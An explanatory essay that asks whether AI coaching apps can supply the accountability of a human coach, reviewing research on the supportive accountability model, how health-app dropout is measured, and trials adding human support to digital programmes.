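# Can AI coaches replace the accountability that human presence provides?

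## What it means to be accountable to a coach

People who want to exercise more, change their diet, follow a treatment or finish a piece of work often look for someone to hold them to it. A coach does this by helping to set a goal, following progress towards it and responding to what happens. Over the past two decades, websites and phone apps have taken over parts of the job. In a human-supported programme, a person still contacts the user by message, phone, video or face to face, while a self-guided programme involves no human contact about the user's progress. An AI coach is software that sets goals, monitors progress and responds to it without a human coach, whether or not it converses with the user. Whether it can replace a human coach depends on what the human coach was doing for the user.

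Suppose Ruth plans to walk four times a week and finds a coach to help her. On Tuesday evening the coach sends her a reminder. The coach also keeps a log of her walks and reads it, so Ruth has both a record and an observer. On Sunday the coach asks her to explain why she walked only twice. She may care a good deal what the coach thinks of her, or not at all. Her answer may also have consequences, such as praise, disappointment or the loss of a deposit. A phone can easily handle the reminder and the record, so the dispute about AI coaches is mostly about the other parts of accountability.

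Recording progress can help people reach their goals even when nobody else sees the record. Harkin, Webb and colleagues (2016), in *Does Monitoring Goal Progress Promote Goal Attainment?*, pooled 138 studies that randomly assigned people to a programme prompting them to monitor their progress or to a control condition. The programmes raised goal attainment by 0.40 standard deviations on average. The effect was 0.43 where people physically recorded their progress and 0.29 where they did not, perhaps because a written log is harder to ignore than a passing impression.

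Monitoring seems to work better when someone else sees it. The effect was 0.55 for monitoring in public, 0.47 for monitoring that people had to report, and 0.19 for monitoring in private. These are comparisons between studies, so the studies with an audience may have differed in other ways too. Harkin and colleagues suggest accountability as one of several explanations. Participants may also have felt publicly committed or wanted to please the experimenter. The overall effect is also uncertain. A standard correction for missing small studies cuts it to 0.19, although Harkin and colleagues think this corrects too much, and the larger studies alone gave 0.33.

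It also matters who is watching. *When goals are known* (2019), by Howard Klein of Ohio State University and colleagues, reports four studies of this question. In one, described in Ohio State University's *Share your goals* (2019), 171 undergraduates moved a slider on a screen to the number 50 as often as they could, then wrote down a goal for a second round. Some showed their goal to a lab assistant in a suit, who introduced himself as a doctoral-level expert. Others showed it to the same man in casual clothes, who introduced himself as a community college student with a part-time job. A third group showed their goals to nobody. Students who had shown their goals to the supposed expert were more committed and performed better. Those who had shown them to the supposed community college student did no better than those who had told no one.

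Outside the laboratory, these ingredients tend to occur together. *Why it Worked* reports interviews with HIV patients in China whose pillboxes logged each dose. Participants described taking their drugs as a promise to their doctors, and they valued the log because it could prove they had kept that promise. One man recalled that it used to be natural to tell the clinicians he had missed nothing.

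### Accountability and its neighbours

Accountability is the expectation that one may have to explain one's actions or inaction to someone else. Adam Smith wrote that an accountable being "must give an account of its actions to some other", and must therefore regulate them according to that other's liking (quoted in Hall, Frink and Buckley, 2015). *An accountability account*, the 2015 paper that quotes him, reviews research on felt accountability, which is how strongly a person reports having this expectation. In Hall, Frink and Buckley's analysis, people who feel accountable to some audience expect that they may be evaluated, may need to explain themselves, and may be rewarded or sanctioned. Because felt accountability is a state of mind, the evaluation need never take place. A client may feel answerable to a coach who never opens their log, or feel no accountability to one who reads every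 line.

Monitoring alone does not make Ruth accountable, because her phone counts her steps whether or not anyone will ask about them. Encouragement is not enough either, since a friend can say "well done" every week, whatever the week was like, without asking her to account for what she did.

Some evidence suggests that people distinguish support from accountability. In *The Assessment of Supportive Accountability in Adults Seeking Obesity Treatment*, Chhabria, Ross and colleagues (2020) gave a 20-item questionnaire to about 350 adults with obesity. The answers fell into three clusters: support for healthy eating, support for exercise, and perceptions of accountability for meeting goals, with items such as "I feel accountable to others". Some of the separation may come from wording, since the support items ask how often other people did something and the accountability items ask how the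 respondent feels. The accountability items also give friends, family or a doctor as examples of "others", so a respondent who felt accountable to software would have no obvious way to report it.

Coercion is harder to distinguish from accountability, because most definitions of accountability mention sanctions. *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, an introduction to accountability in politics, separates it into three parts: giving reasons, debate and judgement, and consequences. It notes that a relationship can have more of one without having more of the others. For example, a coach can press Ruth for detailed reasons and show only mild disapproval, while an app can take ten dollars for every missed walk without asking why. The arrangement becomes coercive when Ruth has no say in it and her reasons cannot change what happens to her. When she is accountable to a coach, she can still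 explain that she was ill or that four walks was an unreasonable target, and a decent coach will take that into account.

### The supportive accountability model

The most prominent explanation of why accountability to a coach would keep a person using a health programme comes from Mohr, Cuijpers and Lehman (2011), in *Supportive Accountability*. They began with the observation that online health programmes lost many of their users and that human support reduced the losses, though hardly anyone had asked how. They found little help in clinical research, so they drew on organisational psychology, theories of motivation and studies of how people communicate through computers.

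Mohr and colleagues set out to explain adherence, the share of the intended programme that a person does, which researchers in this field measure by logins, time on the site or completed modules. Their model does not cover whether Ruth walks. A coach could do everything they recommend and leave her logging in faithfully but walking no more than before.

The model begins with social presence, the sense of being with another social being, in person or through a device. Mohr and colleagues define it more strictly as the presence of another human being, who may be reached by phone or email. *Exploring the Role of In-Person Components for Online Health Behavior Change Interventions* (Santarossa, Kane and colleagues, 2018) similarly argues that human contact through a device can create accountability and support without a meeting. Under the strict definition, an AI coach cannot produce accountability,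 whatever its users feel. *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné, 2026) argues instead that the evaluating audience need not be human, because people apply social norms to machines that talk. Experiments can settle this disagreement, so it should not be settled by definition.

Ruth also has to know what the coach expects and why, and she should help decide it. She has to know in advance that she will have to account for her week. If she learns on Monday that the coach will ask on Sunday, she can examine her week before it goes wrong. If the coach asks without warning, she will put her effort into excuses, which psychologists call defensive bolstering. Mohr and colleagues advise coaches to hold people accountable for the process, such as going for walks, rather than the outcome, such as losing weight. In the organisational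 research they draw on, answering for the process made people more likely to do the task, while answering for outcomes they could not directly control mostly lowered adherence and caused distress. Targets still have side effects, though. A user who has agreed to log in three times a week may do so without doing anything useful there.

The coach must then monitor performance, since nobody can ask about walks without knowing about them. But monitoring can backfire, because people comply less when they find it controlling or don't get an adequate explanation for it. Mohr and colleagues therefore want the coach to explain the monitoring beforehand, present it as a source of feedback and attach no negative consequences to a missed goal. This seems to conflict with the definition from Hall and colleagues, which requires some possible reward or sanction. The two are compatible if the coach's regard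 is itself the reward. Ruth loses no money when she skips a walk, but she would rather not have to tell her coach that she skipped it.

How she takes the question depends on two qualities of the relationship. The first is legitimacy, her sense that this coach is entitled to ask. It rests on the coach's expertise, trustworthiness and benevolence, and on reciprocity, which means the coach gives her something in return, such as time, attention or help with problems. A demand from someone who lacks legitimacy can make her do less, to regain her freedom. The second is bond, or how much she likes the coach, which Mohr and colleagues expect to strengthen the effect of accountability. An AI coach can display expertise and a caring manner. It is less clear that it can offer reciprocity, whereas Ruth knows that a human coach who phones for twenty minutes has given her that time.

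The strength of these effects depends on two things, which Mohr and colleagues call moderators. The first is Ruth's motivation. If she loves walking, she may not need a coach. Otherwise, accountability should help only while she is struggling. Once she walks reliably, more check-ins may feel like control or doubt about her competence, and her adherence may even fall. This prediction is at least as relevant to AI coaches as to people who charge by the hour, because software costs very little to keep running.

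The other moderator is the medium. In research that Mohr and colleagues review, people who communicate by text disclose more, and they tend to make up for the missing face and voice with flattering guesses about the other party, especially when they expect further contact. In one finding, long-term correspondents who received photographs of each other felt less warmly toward each other than those who did not. This research concerned human correspondents, but most AI coaches also communicate by typed messages, and the lack of a face may handicap them less than one might expect.

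### How far anyone has tested it

Mohr and colleagues called the model their "best guess" and wrote that its components "have not been tested in clinical interventions". Researchers have since used it widely but done little to test it. In *Application of the Supportive Accountability Model in Digital Health Interventions*, Kwok, Cheung and colleagues (2025) searched the literature in February 2024 and found 36 studies of human-supported programmes, 22 of which named the model as their guide. All but one of those 22 described how the programme encouraged accountability, usually through check-ins, goal setting and discussion of programme use. Fourteen did not explicitly describe how to build a bond. Expertise was the part of legitimacy that got the most attention, but in 14 studies it was unclear whether participants were told about the coaches' expertise, and few researchers asked participants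 whether they found the coach trustworthy or knowledgeable. Coaches reached people by phone or video in 23 of the 36 programmes and by text in 23, with some using both. The review leaves to future studies whether the medium, or the user's own motivation, changes how well the support works.

Kwok and colleagues also overstate slightly when they report that they saw no study use an instrument to measure accountability, because they reviewed the questionnaire study by Chhabria and colleagues. Its second part used a six-month weight-loss trial with 80 participants. Some got paper food records and an ordinary scale, some got a Fitbit activity tracker with a connected scale and app, and the rest got the same devices plus 14 short coaching calls. At six months, the group with the calls scored clearly higher on supportive accountability than the other two. Higher scores went with better food choices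 and more self-monitoring. They also went with more weight loss, but that link was not statistically significant.

That is encouraging for the model, though the calls provided advice and company as well as accountability, and the total score mixes support with accountability. The wider literature has the same problem. *Human Support in App-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapies for Emotional Disorders*, an earlier review of therapy apps, found several studies that based their coaching on such models, but none that tested the effect of doing so separately from the effect of the whole treatment. A proper test would keep the coach and vary one ingredient, for instance by telling only half the participants in advance that the coach will ask them to account for what they did. Without such tests, the model is best used as a list of plausible ingredients, but it is a poor guide to which of them an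 AI coach could leave out.

### Kinds of AI coach

The simplest AI coach holds no conversation and only sends notifications, learning from the user's responses when to send them and in what form. If Ruth ignored a seven o'clock morning prompt for a week, for example, it might move the prompt to noon. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a systematic review, describes a more elaborate system for treating pain, which used repeated feedback from patients to adjust the amount and kind of contact each one got next. Therapists did part of the work, so it was a human-supported programme with an AI scheduler. A system like this is good at reminders and records, but nothing in it obviously leads Ruth to expect that she will have to explain herself.

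Conversational coaches can at least ask questions. Early ones recited prewritten lines. *Artificial Intelligence as a Personal Coach*, a narrative review, describes a Danish experiment with one such robot, after which participants were more confident than a control group that they would keep up the change they had chosen. Current coaches run on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and can respond to whatever excuse Ruth comes up with. Leon, the career coach that Schimpf and colleagues built, asked employed adults about their background and priorities, then helped them set goals. Aimi, in *Structured Large Language Model Workflows for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change*, practises a counselling style that draws out a person's own reasons for changing. Participants rated Aimi about the same as a novice human coach on language, relevance and engagement,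 and it replied in about 5 seconds, compared with 38 for the human. But these ratings only cover the conversation, and a pleasant conversation may not leave a person expecting to have to explain anything next week.

Simulated peers take part in the activity instead of supervising it. *When Workout Buddies Are Virtual* (2026) distinguishes coaches, whose role rests on expertise and authority, from peers, whose role rests on similarity and mutual accountability. It also cites evidence that explicitly labeling an agent as AI weakens its legitimacy as a peer, which makes sense because software does not get tired from exercise.

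Peers can still raise effort. In a 2014 experiment that Michigan State University (2025) describes, people held planks alone or alongside a partner on a screen. On average, those with a human partner lasted 1 minute 20 seconds longer than those with no partner, and those with a software-generated partner lasted 33 seconds longer. The experimenters were looking for the Köhler effect, which *Effects of the Interactive Features of Virtual Partner on Individual Exercise Level* explains as the extra effort that the least capable members of a team make, in part because they see the group's success as depending on them. This social influence is not quite accountability, since nobody has to explain anything.

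### What "replace" could mean

Whether AI can replace the accountability a human coach provides is at least three questions, and each should be answered by comparing AI with a human coach. Software that does better than no support is useful, but that doesn't show it can replace a coach.

Researchers can find out whether AI produces the same felt accountability by asking people, provided that the questionnaire allows for a non-human audience. Kwok and colleagues recommend a six-item Supportive Accountability Inventory, which covers whether users believe that the coach pays attention to their progress and expects effort from them. Those items could be used for software with little change.

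Does an AI coach produce the same persistence as a human one? Ruth might keep opening the app but stop walking, or keep walking but stop opening the app. High engagement figures for AI coaches are weak evidence without a comparison group. *Personalization of Training and Weight Reduction Using Artificial Intelligence*, a scoping review, gives two examples. A study of Paola kept 90 per cent of its participants for 12 weeks but had no control group. People who engaged more with Lark lost more weight, but keener people might both engage more and lose more weight anyway.

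And does it produce the same results, both in walks taken and in what the walks were meant to achieve? A coach can succeed on the earlier questions and fail on this one. In the weight-loss trial, the calls clearly raised accountability scores, but it remained uncertain whether those scores were linked to weight loss. Conversely, an AI coach might get Ruth walking four times a week by helping her choose better times and shorter routes, even if she feels answerable to nobody.

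## How dropout from health apps is defined and how common it is

Published dropout rates for health apps range from under 10 per cent to over 99 per cent. Some apps are harder to stick with than others, but much of the variation arises because researchers count different things. They have used "dropout" to describe never opening the app, using it for a week and then forgetting about it, completing only half the programme, and completing all of it but ignoring the final questionnaire.

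### Leaving the study and leaving the app

Eysenbach (2005), in *The Law of Attrition*, observed that a substantial proportion of people in any trial of an online health programme leave the trial or stop using the programme before the end. People who fail to return the researchers' questionnaires are study dropouts. People who stop using the programme are usage dropouts, even if they still answer questions about it. Eysenbach suspected that study dropout usually follows usage dropout, because people who lose interest in a programme soon lose interest in the study as well.

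The share of people who leave a study and the share who stop using the app can still differ widely. MoodGym is a website with five modules for people with depression. In one trial that Eysenbach cites, researchers could still follow up 74.7 per cent of the MoodGym group after six weeks, but only 22.5 per cent completed all five modules. The dropout rate was therefore about 25 per cent by the first measure and about 77 per cent by the second. *Adolescent Engagement With a Multicomponent mHealth Tool* describes a similar gap in a trial of a healthy-lifestyle app for teenagers. In that trial, 147 participants completed the final survey, but 121 of the 159 who had installed the app never opened it in the second half of the trial.

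Researchers also measure uptake, the share of people who use the app at least once, and adherence. In trials, they often count participants as adherent if they complete a minimum share of the programme, then report how many did. A lower minimum produces a higher adherence rate, even if participants behave identically.

The meanings of "dropout" and "attrition" vary between studies. Eysenbach used "dropout" for people lost to follow-up. *Retention and Engagement in Culturally Adapted Digital Mental Health Interventions*, a review of 23 studies, calls this "attrition" and uses "dropout" for not completing the programme. Meyerowitz-Katz, Ravi and colleagues (2020), in *Rates of Attrition and Dropout in App-Based Interventions for Chronic Disease*, define attrition as patients not using the app. Readers have to check what the researchers counted to know what a percentage means.

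### One thousand people and one app

Suppose, for example, that 1,000 people enrol in a trial of an eight-week walking app with one module a week, and the researchers ask everyone to complete at least six modules.

| What the researchers count | People who did it | "Dropout rate" |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the app at least once | 920 | 8% |
| Answered the questionnaire at eight weeks | 810 | 19% |
| Answered the questionnaire at six months | 720 | 28% |
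| Completed at least six modules | 570 | 43% |
| Opened the app during week eight | 400 | 60% |
| Completed all eight modules | 300 | 70% |
| Opened the app on the last day | 160 | 84% |

Every row describes the same people. Only 400 people were using the app in week eight, so at least 410 of those who answered that week's questionnaire were not. The choice of denominator also matters, because leaving out the 80 people who never opened the app raises the share who completed six modules from 57 to 62 per cent without changing the number who completed them.

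Suppose Ruth, one of the 1,000, answers both questionnaires but stops opening the app in week five because by then she walks four times a week without it. She counts as a dropout in four of the seven rows.

The dropout rate also depends on when researchers measure it. Eysenbach cites a study of a website where 58 heart patients could record their condition and exchange messages with clinicians. Twenty-six of them used it over the first three months, 16 were still using it after a year, eight after two years and four after three, giving dropout rates of 55, 72, 86 and 93 per cent. Eysenbach therefore recommends plotting usage over the whole period and reporting a "usage half-life", the time it takes for half the users to stop. A constant rate of loss suggests that people leave for all sorts of reasons, while a steep early fall followed by a plateau suggests that the programme enrolled many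 people it didn't suit.

People often drop out of health apps early. *Digital Multidomain Lifestyle Intervention for Community-Dwelling Older Adults* reports that 60 of 108 participants (55.6 per cent) used a lifestyle app until week 12. Of the other 48, almost half had stopped within two weeks or never started. They most often cited lack of time. A coach who first asked about progress after a month would be too late for many of these people.

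### The 2025 meta-analysis of depression and anxiety apps

The most useful recent figures come from *Uptake, Adherence, and Attrition in Clinical Trials of Depression and Anxiety Apps*, by Claudia Liu of Deakin University and colleagues, published in *JAMA Psychiatry* in November 2025. They pooled 79 randomised trials, with 92 groups given an app and 78 control groups, and reported each measure separately.

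AJMC's *Addressing Uptake, Adherence, and Attrition in Mental Health Apps* (2025) reports uptake of 92.4 per cent. Adherence was 61.8 per cent. Psychiatric News Alert's *Smartphone Apps for Anxiety, Depression Show High Uptake, Moderate Adherence* (2025) defines adherence as the share of participants who completed the minimum time or content that their trial required. Study dropout was 18.6 per cent at the end of treatment and 28.4 per cent at follow-up.

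Results vary widely around these averages. AJMC gives a 95 per cent prediction interval for each average, the range in which the result of a new, similar trial would probably fall. For study dropout at the end of treatment, the interval runs from 2.4 to 68.3 per cent, so the average is almost no help in predicting the next trial's result. For uptake, it runs from 48.4 to 99.4 per cent. The interval for adherence is much narrower, from 53.2 to 69.7 per cent, but it is based on only 21 of the 92 app groups.

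Adherence in those 21 groups may also have been unusually high. Only a quarter of the trials reported adherence, and researchers whose participants barely used the app had less reason to publish the number. Psychiatric News Alert notes that the pooled figure may therefore be too high. In the 13 trials that required every module, adherence was 59 per cent. It was somewhat higher for apps that gave clear instructions (67 per cent), monitored symptoms (67 per cent) or offered personalisation (69 per cent), but too few trials reported these comparisons for firm conclusions about any one feature.

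Liu and colleagues also found lower study dropout in trials with reminders and in trials with human contact, which they suggest "may foster a sense of accountability and connection". The supportive accountability model would predict lower dropout with human contact, but those trials may also have had more money to spend on following up with participants. Only trials that randomly vary the amount of human support can separate these explanations.

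It is also unclear whom the participants felt accountable to. According to HCPLive's *Mental Health Apps Gain High Uptake but Struggle With Adherence, Retention* (2025), 78.5 per cent of the trials included human contact, but only 30.4 per cent of the app groups had professional guidance, so much of the contact was presumably with research staff. A participant who has spoken to a friendly research assistant may return the final questionnaire out of politeness, even if she has not used the app.

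Reminders are easier for software to supply, and about 71 per cent of the app groups already had them. Study dropout was lower in apps without gamification, meaning game elements such as points and badges. This might be because points and badges give users a record and a small reward but nobody to answer to. The difference could also be due to chance, since only about 16 app groups had any gamification, or designers may tend to add game elements to programmes they expect people to find dull.

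People who got an app were 1.49 times as likely to leave the study as people on a waiting list, though the prediction interval was 0.34 to 6.48. People on a waiting list usually get the app at the end, which gives them a reason to stay. Study dropout did not differ meaningfully between app groups and other kinds of control group.

Liu and colleagues compare their figures with dropout of about 17 per cent in trials of face-to-face psychotherapy and 15 to 30 per cent in drug trials, and conclude that dropout is a problem for mental health treatment in general. That seems right for study dropout, but people using apps may still do less of their treatment. *Does remote match reality?* compares an app for panic disorder with face-to-face therapy. Dropout was 19.3 per cent with the app and 14.5 per cent with face-to-face therapy, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the app group,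 adherence averaged about 86 per cent for the lessons, but only 56.4 per cent of participants completed the minimum of five exercises in which they deliberately brought on their symptoms or faced what they feared. A quarter recorded no such exercise. These exercises are much harder than reading about panic, and a therapist who asked about them each week would at least have known who was avoiding them.

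*Identifying what works in mental health apps through meta-regression analyses* covers a wider set of 169 trials with 41,807 participants, most of whom did not have a clinical diagnosis. After about six weeks on average, 28.0 per cent of people in the app groups had dropped out, compared with 23.7 per cent in the comparison groups. Liu and colleagues also reported 28 per cent dropout, but at a much later follow-up.

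### Earlier estimates

Writers on health apps often cite an older dropout figure of 43 per cent from a review by Meyerowitz-Katz and colleagues, which pooled 17 studies of apps for chronic disease and healthier living. Average dropout was 40 per cent in randomised trials and 49 per cent in observational studies, but the studies varied so much that an average means little. In the trial with the lowest dropout, about 9 per cent over a year, patients counted as users even if they sent only one report through the app. The highest dropout rate was 86 per cent, for a diet app with almost 190,000 users, but only 2 per cent of its users kept up the continuous use expected to improve their health. Meyerowitz-Katz and colleagues thought that differing definitions probably explained why dropout was so similar in trials and observational studies.

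The best-known estimate for depression apps avoids this problem by counting only study dropout. In *Dropout rates in clinical trials of smartphone apps for depressive symptoms* (2020), Torous and colleagues pooled 18 trials with 3,336 participants and found dropout of 26.2 per cent. Correcting for publication bias, by estimating what unpublished trials would have found, raised this to 47.8 per cent. The exact figure is uncertain, but a higher rate is plausible because larger trials had higher dropout and a small trial that loses half its participants is hard to publish. Dropout was lower in trials that offered human feedback or let people track their mood in the app.

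Missed research assessments are a standardised measure but a poor proxy for use, as the MoodGym and teenage-lifestyle trials show. Torous and colleagues had hoped these assessments would offer "a standardized and practical proxy" for engagement, in a paper quoted by The Mental Elf, a website that summarises mental health research.

The usual dropout figure for programmes that hold conversations is 21.8 per cent. It comes from *Attrition in Conversational Agent–Delivered Mental Health Interventions* (Jabir, Lin and colleagues, 2024), which pooled 41 trials and again counted people who missed the assessment at the end of treatment. Dropout was 18 per cent in trials of up to eight weeks and 27 per cent in longer ones. These figures are weak evidence about current AI coaches, because the search for trials took place in June 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and 29 of the 41 programmes followed fixed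 rules.

Jabir and colleagues found that in trials longer than eight weeks, roughly a fifth of participants dropped out when the programme included human support and a third when it did not. There was no significant difference in shorter trials or when trials of all lengths were combined. This pattern would make sense if novelty keeps people engaged for the first weeks and human support matters more later, but it rests on 15 long trials. In another exploratory comparison, 15 per cent of participants dropped out of trials that let people enrol in person, against 28 per cent in trials with only remote enrolment. Meeting someone once may be enough to make people feel accountable to the study, but it is just as likely that people who will travel to enrol are more motivated to begin with.

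Dropout was 30 per cent for programmes with no visible character and 10 per cent for those with an animated or filmed one. This difference is probably weak evidence about social presence, because 14 of the 15 programmes without a character were versions of one depression programme, Deprexis. The comparison is therefore largely between Deprexis and the other programmes.

### What happens outside trials

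These trial figures overstate how many people keep using the apps, because far fewer persist when no researcher is involved. *Objective User Engagement With Mental Health Apps* (Baumel, Muench and colleagues, 2019) studied 93 popular Android apps using a data company's panel of phone users. For the median app, 3.9 per cent of the people who had installed and opened it used it on day 15, and 3.3 per cent on day 30.

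Baumel and colleagues suggest that trials do better because research coordinators talk to participants, send them repeated assessments and often pay them to respond, and because volunteers are more willing than the average downloader. A trial of a self-guided app therefore supplies some accountability of its own, since participants know that somebody at a university will ask how they got on. When MoodGym was open to anyone on the internet, 97 of 19,607 users (0.5 per cent) completed all five modules, compared with 22.5 per cent in the trial. Eysenbach attributes the slower losses in the trial to "push" factors such as contact from research assistants. Some of the difference must also come from casual visitors who never meant to finish, but how much is unknown.

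Newer data show the same steep decline. *Real-World Meditation App Engagement* (Adams, Davies and colleagues, 2026) followed 668 people who had just downloaded Medito, a free meditation app, in 2024. The share using it was 27.7 per cent on day 7, 18.9 per cent on day 14 and 16.3 per cent on day 30. The median user had planned 300 minutes of meditation for the first month and did 16. Daily use was higher than for the median app in the older study, but these users had agreed to fill in a long survey, so they were probably more committed than most. Daily figures also overstate quitting, because someone who meditates every other day is counted as absent half the time.

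*A one-stop shop* reports that people downloaded an app for adults with ADHD more than 18,000 times in a year, but only about 12,000 people actively used it and about 6,400 came back.

Language models have not obviously solved the dropout problem. Schäfer, Krause and Köhler (2026), in *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance*, studied Clare, a mental health chatbot that people could text or phone. Of 527 people who completed a first survey in 2023 and 2024, 369 registered and 348 became active users. Of the active users, 53 met the criteria for continued participation at four weeks and 21, or 6 per cent, did at eight weeks. The criteria required people to complete questionnaires as well as use Clare, so some of the other 327 may have kept talking to it. But even among the 53 who remained at four weeks, the average number of calls fell from 1.8 in the first week to 0.4 in the fourth.

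Mental, a commercial AI conversation app aimed mainly at men, seems to have done much better. *Real-World Engagement With a Generative AI Conversational Agent for Mental Health Support* (McAlister, Jewell and Huberty, 2026) reports that 92.6 per cent of sessions led to another. Heavy users influence this figure more than typical users do because they have more sessions. If one person has 100 sessions and nine people have one each, 99 of the 109 sessions (91 per cent) lead to another, even though nine of the ten people never return. Among Mental's users, 69.4 per cent returned after their first session, and 25 per cent had ten or more sessions.

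Those numbers are still high, but they cover only paying subscribers in the United States. McAlister and colleagues left out the American users without a paid subscription, who made up about two-thirds of the total in that period. Eysenbach proposed in 2005 that people are less likely to abandon something they have paid for. McAlister and colleagues work for a research firm that the app's maker hired, though they planned the analysis before they saw the data.

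Prescribed apps may retain more users. In Germany, doctors and psychotherapists can prescribe certified health apps, and public insurers pay for them. Höfer, Wasem and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Health Applications for Mental Disorders in Germany Among Users and Nonusers*, surveyed people whose insurer had sent them an activation code for a mental health app. Of the 700 who answered the question, 58.4 per cent said they had completed the programme, ranging from 44 per cent among those aged 18–40 to 76 per cent among those over 60. People who finish a programme are probably more likely to answer a survey about it, and nobody checked their answers against usage records. But even if nobody else among the 2,000 people invited had finished, the completion rate would be about 20 per cent, far above that of the open MoodGym site.

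A prescription might create accountability to the doctor who wrote it, but the survey can't show that because prescribed users also have a diagnosis, an app that regulators have vetted and no bill to pay. Among those who had not finished or were unsure, 55.5 per cent gave lack of motivation as a reason for stopping, and 44.7 per cent said the app was not personal enough.

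## What human support adds to a health app

Liu et al. and Jabir et al. found lower study dropout in some trials with human support, but comparisons between trials can't show whether the support was the reason. To find out, researchers have to give everyone the same programme and randomly assign some participants to receive human support as well.

### The same programme with and without a person

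Selfapy is a 12-week online course for depression based on cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people change unhelpful habits of thought and behaviour. Haaf, Schefft and colleagues (2024), in *Working alliance and its link to guidance in an internet-based intervention*, analysed a trial that gave the course to 301 people and added weekly phone calls from a trainee psychotherapist for about half of them. When the course ended, 12.6 per cent of the people with calls failed to return the questionnaire, compared with 22.7 per cent of those without. However, the two groups were similar in how many people finished the six core modules. The figures were 86.1 per cent with calls and 82.7 per cent without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The higher return rate is therefore weak evidence that the calls kept people going with the course, since people who had calls may have returned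 the questionnaire out of politeness.

Symptoms improved by similar amounts. On a standard depression scale, the average score fell from 30.1 to 16.6 with calls and from 30.5 to 18.5 without. Twelve weeks after the course ended, more than half of all participants had dropped out of the study, and the dropout rate no longer differed between the groups. The calls also took nearly three hours of a therapist's time per participant, with an average of eight calls lasting 22 minutes each. But human support had little room to help in Selfapy, because more than four in five people finished the core modules without it.

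*Does Brief Telephone Support Improve Engagement With a Web-Based Weight Management Intervention?* (Dennison, Morrison and colleagues, 2014) reports a trial of POWeR, a British weight-loss website. The trial involved almost no human contact, and participants signed up, gave consent and answered questionnaires online. Of the 511 people given immediate access to the site, 264 used it alone and 247 were also offered two short coaching calls, one after a week and one after four weeks. The coaches followed a protocol based on the supportive accountability model and could see how often each person had used the site. They explained how they would monitor progress, praised people who had logged in and gently asked the others why they hadn't. Of those offered coaching, 25.9 per cent completed the three core sessions, compared with 17.8 per cent of those who used the site alone.

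That is a good result for two calls that averaged seven and a half minutes, especially as 58 per cent of the people offered coaching never took a call. The base was very low, though, and the median participant in both groups completed only one session. Estimated weight loss was 2.3 kg with coaching and 2.0 kg without. The difference was not statistically significant, and most participants never reported their final weight.

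Written support may have a similar effect. Simon, Steinmetz and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring dropout in internet-delivered cognitive behavioral therapy for insomnia*, compared three versions of an eight-module course for people who sleep badly. Everyone got automatic reminders and calls from a psychologist at the start and end of the course. In the full-guidance group, the psychologist also wrote to patients after each module. In the on-demand group, patients could write to the psychologist whenever they liked, but the psychologist never wrote first. The basic group got nothing more. Within 12 weeks, 60.8 per cent of the 148 patients with full guidance had completed at least seven modules, compared with 43.4 per cent of the 53 with guidance on demand and 53.1 per cent of the 32 with the basic version. These differences were not statistically significant, and the groups were small and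 uneven.

The dropouts' explanations suggest how a coach might help. Only 38 of the 103 answered a survey about why they had stopped. They most often blamed distractions from daily life, followed by difficulty starting again after a break. Twenty-five of them said they still intended to finish, but only nine went on to complete all eight modules. These people seemed to have a goal but no particular reason to act on it in a given week. A coach's Sunday question is supposed to give them that reason.

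It is less clear that one more conversation helps people who already get written feedback from a therapist. Eicher, Heinrich and colleagues (2025), in *Is one additional phone call enough?*, studied 394 people taking a seven-module depression course from a German health insurer. Therapists sent everyone written feedback after each module. They also offered 206 of the participants a 15-minute call after the second module, because earlier users had most often quit around that point. Usage dropout, defined as not starting all seven modules, was 30.5 per cent among people offered the call and 36.1 per cent among the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Only 118 people had the call, and three-quarters of them had already begun the next module, so it came too late to prepare them for it. Eicher and colleagues cite an earlier trial in which weekly calls added to written feedback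 did reduce usage dropout, but took about 73 minutes per patient.

| Trial | Support added | Missed the final questionnaire (with / without support) | Did the required part of the programme (with / without support) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haaf and colleagues | Weekly calls | 12.6% / 22.7% | 86.1% / 82.7% |
| Dennison and colleagues | Two short calls | 78.5% / 84.8% | 25.9% / 17.8% |
| Simon and colleagues | Written feedback after each module | – | 60.8% / 53.1% |
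| Eicher and colleagues | One extra call | – | 69.5% / 63.9% |

Use was higher with human support in every comparison, by 3 to 8 percentage points, but only the POWeR difference is statistically significant. The insomnia row excludes the on-demand group, which did worse than the basic group.

### Why pooled results find so little difference

Reviews that pool many trials find that human support has little or no effect on dropout. *Effectiveness of digital interventions for eight mental disorders* (Harrer, Miguel and colleagues, 2025) combined 168 trials with 22,144 patients, whose diagnoses included depression, insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder, and found that dropout was not substantially higher in unguided programmes than in guided ones. *Self‐Guided Psychological Interventions for the Treatment and Prevention of Eating Disorders* (Linardon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) included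 ten trials that directly compared self-help with and without professional guidance. The odds of dropping out were almost the same without guidance as with it (odds ratio 0.97).

Both reviews measured dropout from studies, which Harrer and colleagues stress is not the same as stopping treatment, so neither result contradicts the POWeR trial, in which coaching increased use.

Linardon and colleagues found that guided self-help reduced symptoms by 0.26 standard deviations more than unguided self-help. Because dropout was the same, they suggest that this benefit may not come entirely from people doing more of the programme. But they seem to overlook that their dropout figure doesn't measure how much of the programme anyone did.

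The choice of measure explains only part of the conflict. In the Selfapy trial, study dropout was ten percentage points lower with calls, while use hardly differed. That conflicts with the pooled results even on the measure they used.

Some of the remaining disagreement may be due to chance. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the eating-disorder result runs from 0.66 to 1.44. If 20 per cent of people with guidance dropped out, the average dropout rate without guidance could plausibly be from 14 to 26 per cent. Guidance could therefore raise or lower dropout by enough to matter to a clinic.

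Harrer and colleagues' comparison is also weak because it mostly sets guided programmes in some trials against unguided programmes in others. This can matter a lot, as the symptom results show. Across all the trials, unguided programmes reduced symptoms by only 0.05 standard deviations less than guided ones. But in two trials that tested both versions of the same programme against a waiting list, the unguided version did worse by 0.27 in one and 0.48 in the other. The 0.27 gap comes from the Selfapy trial, for which Haaf and colleagues cite a direct comparison that found a gap of 0.20, with a confidence interval that just includes zero.

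Unguided programmes also involve more contact than the name suggests. Every patient in Harrer and colleagues' trials had a diagnostic interview, so most had probably talked to someone about their problem before starting. The reviewers also counted programmes as unguided even if they sent reminders or motivational messages. Programmes that reported no encouragement of any kind, human or automatic, had smaller effects than digital programmes overall: 0.47 against 0.62 for depression, and 0.74 against 0.94 for insomnia.

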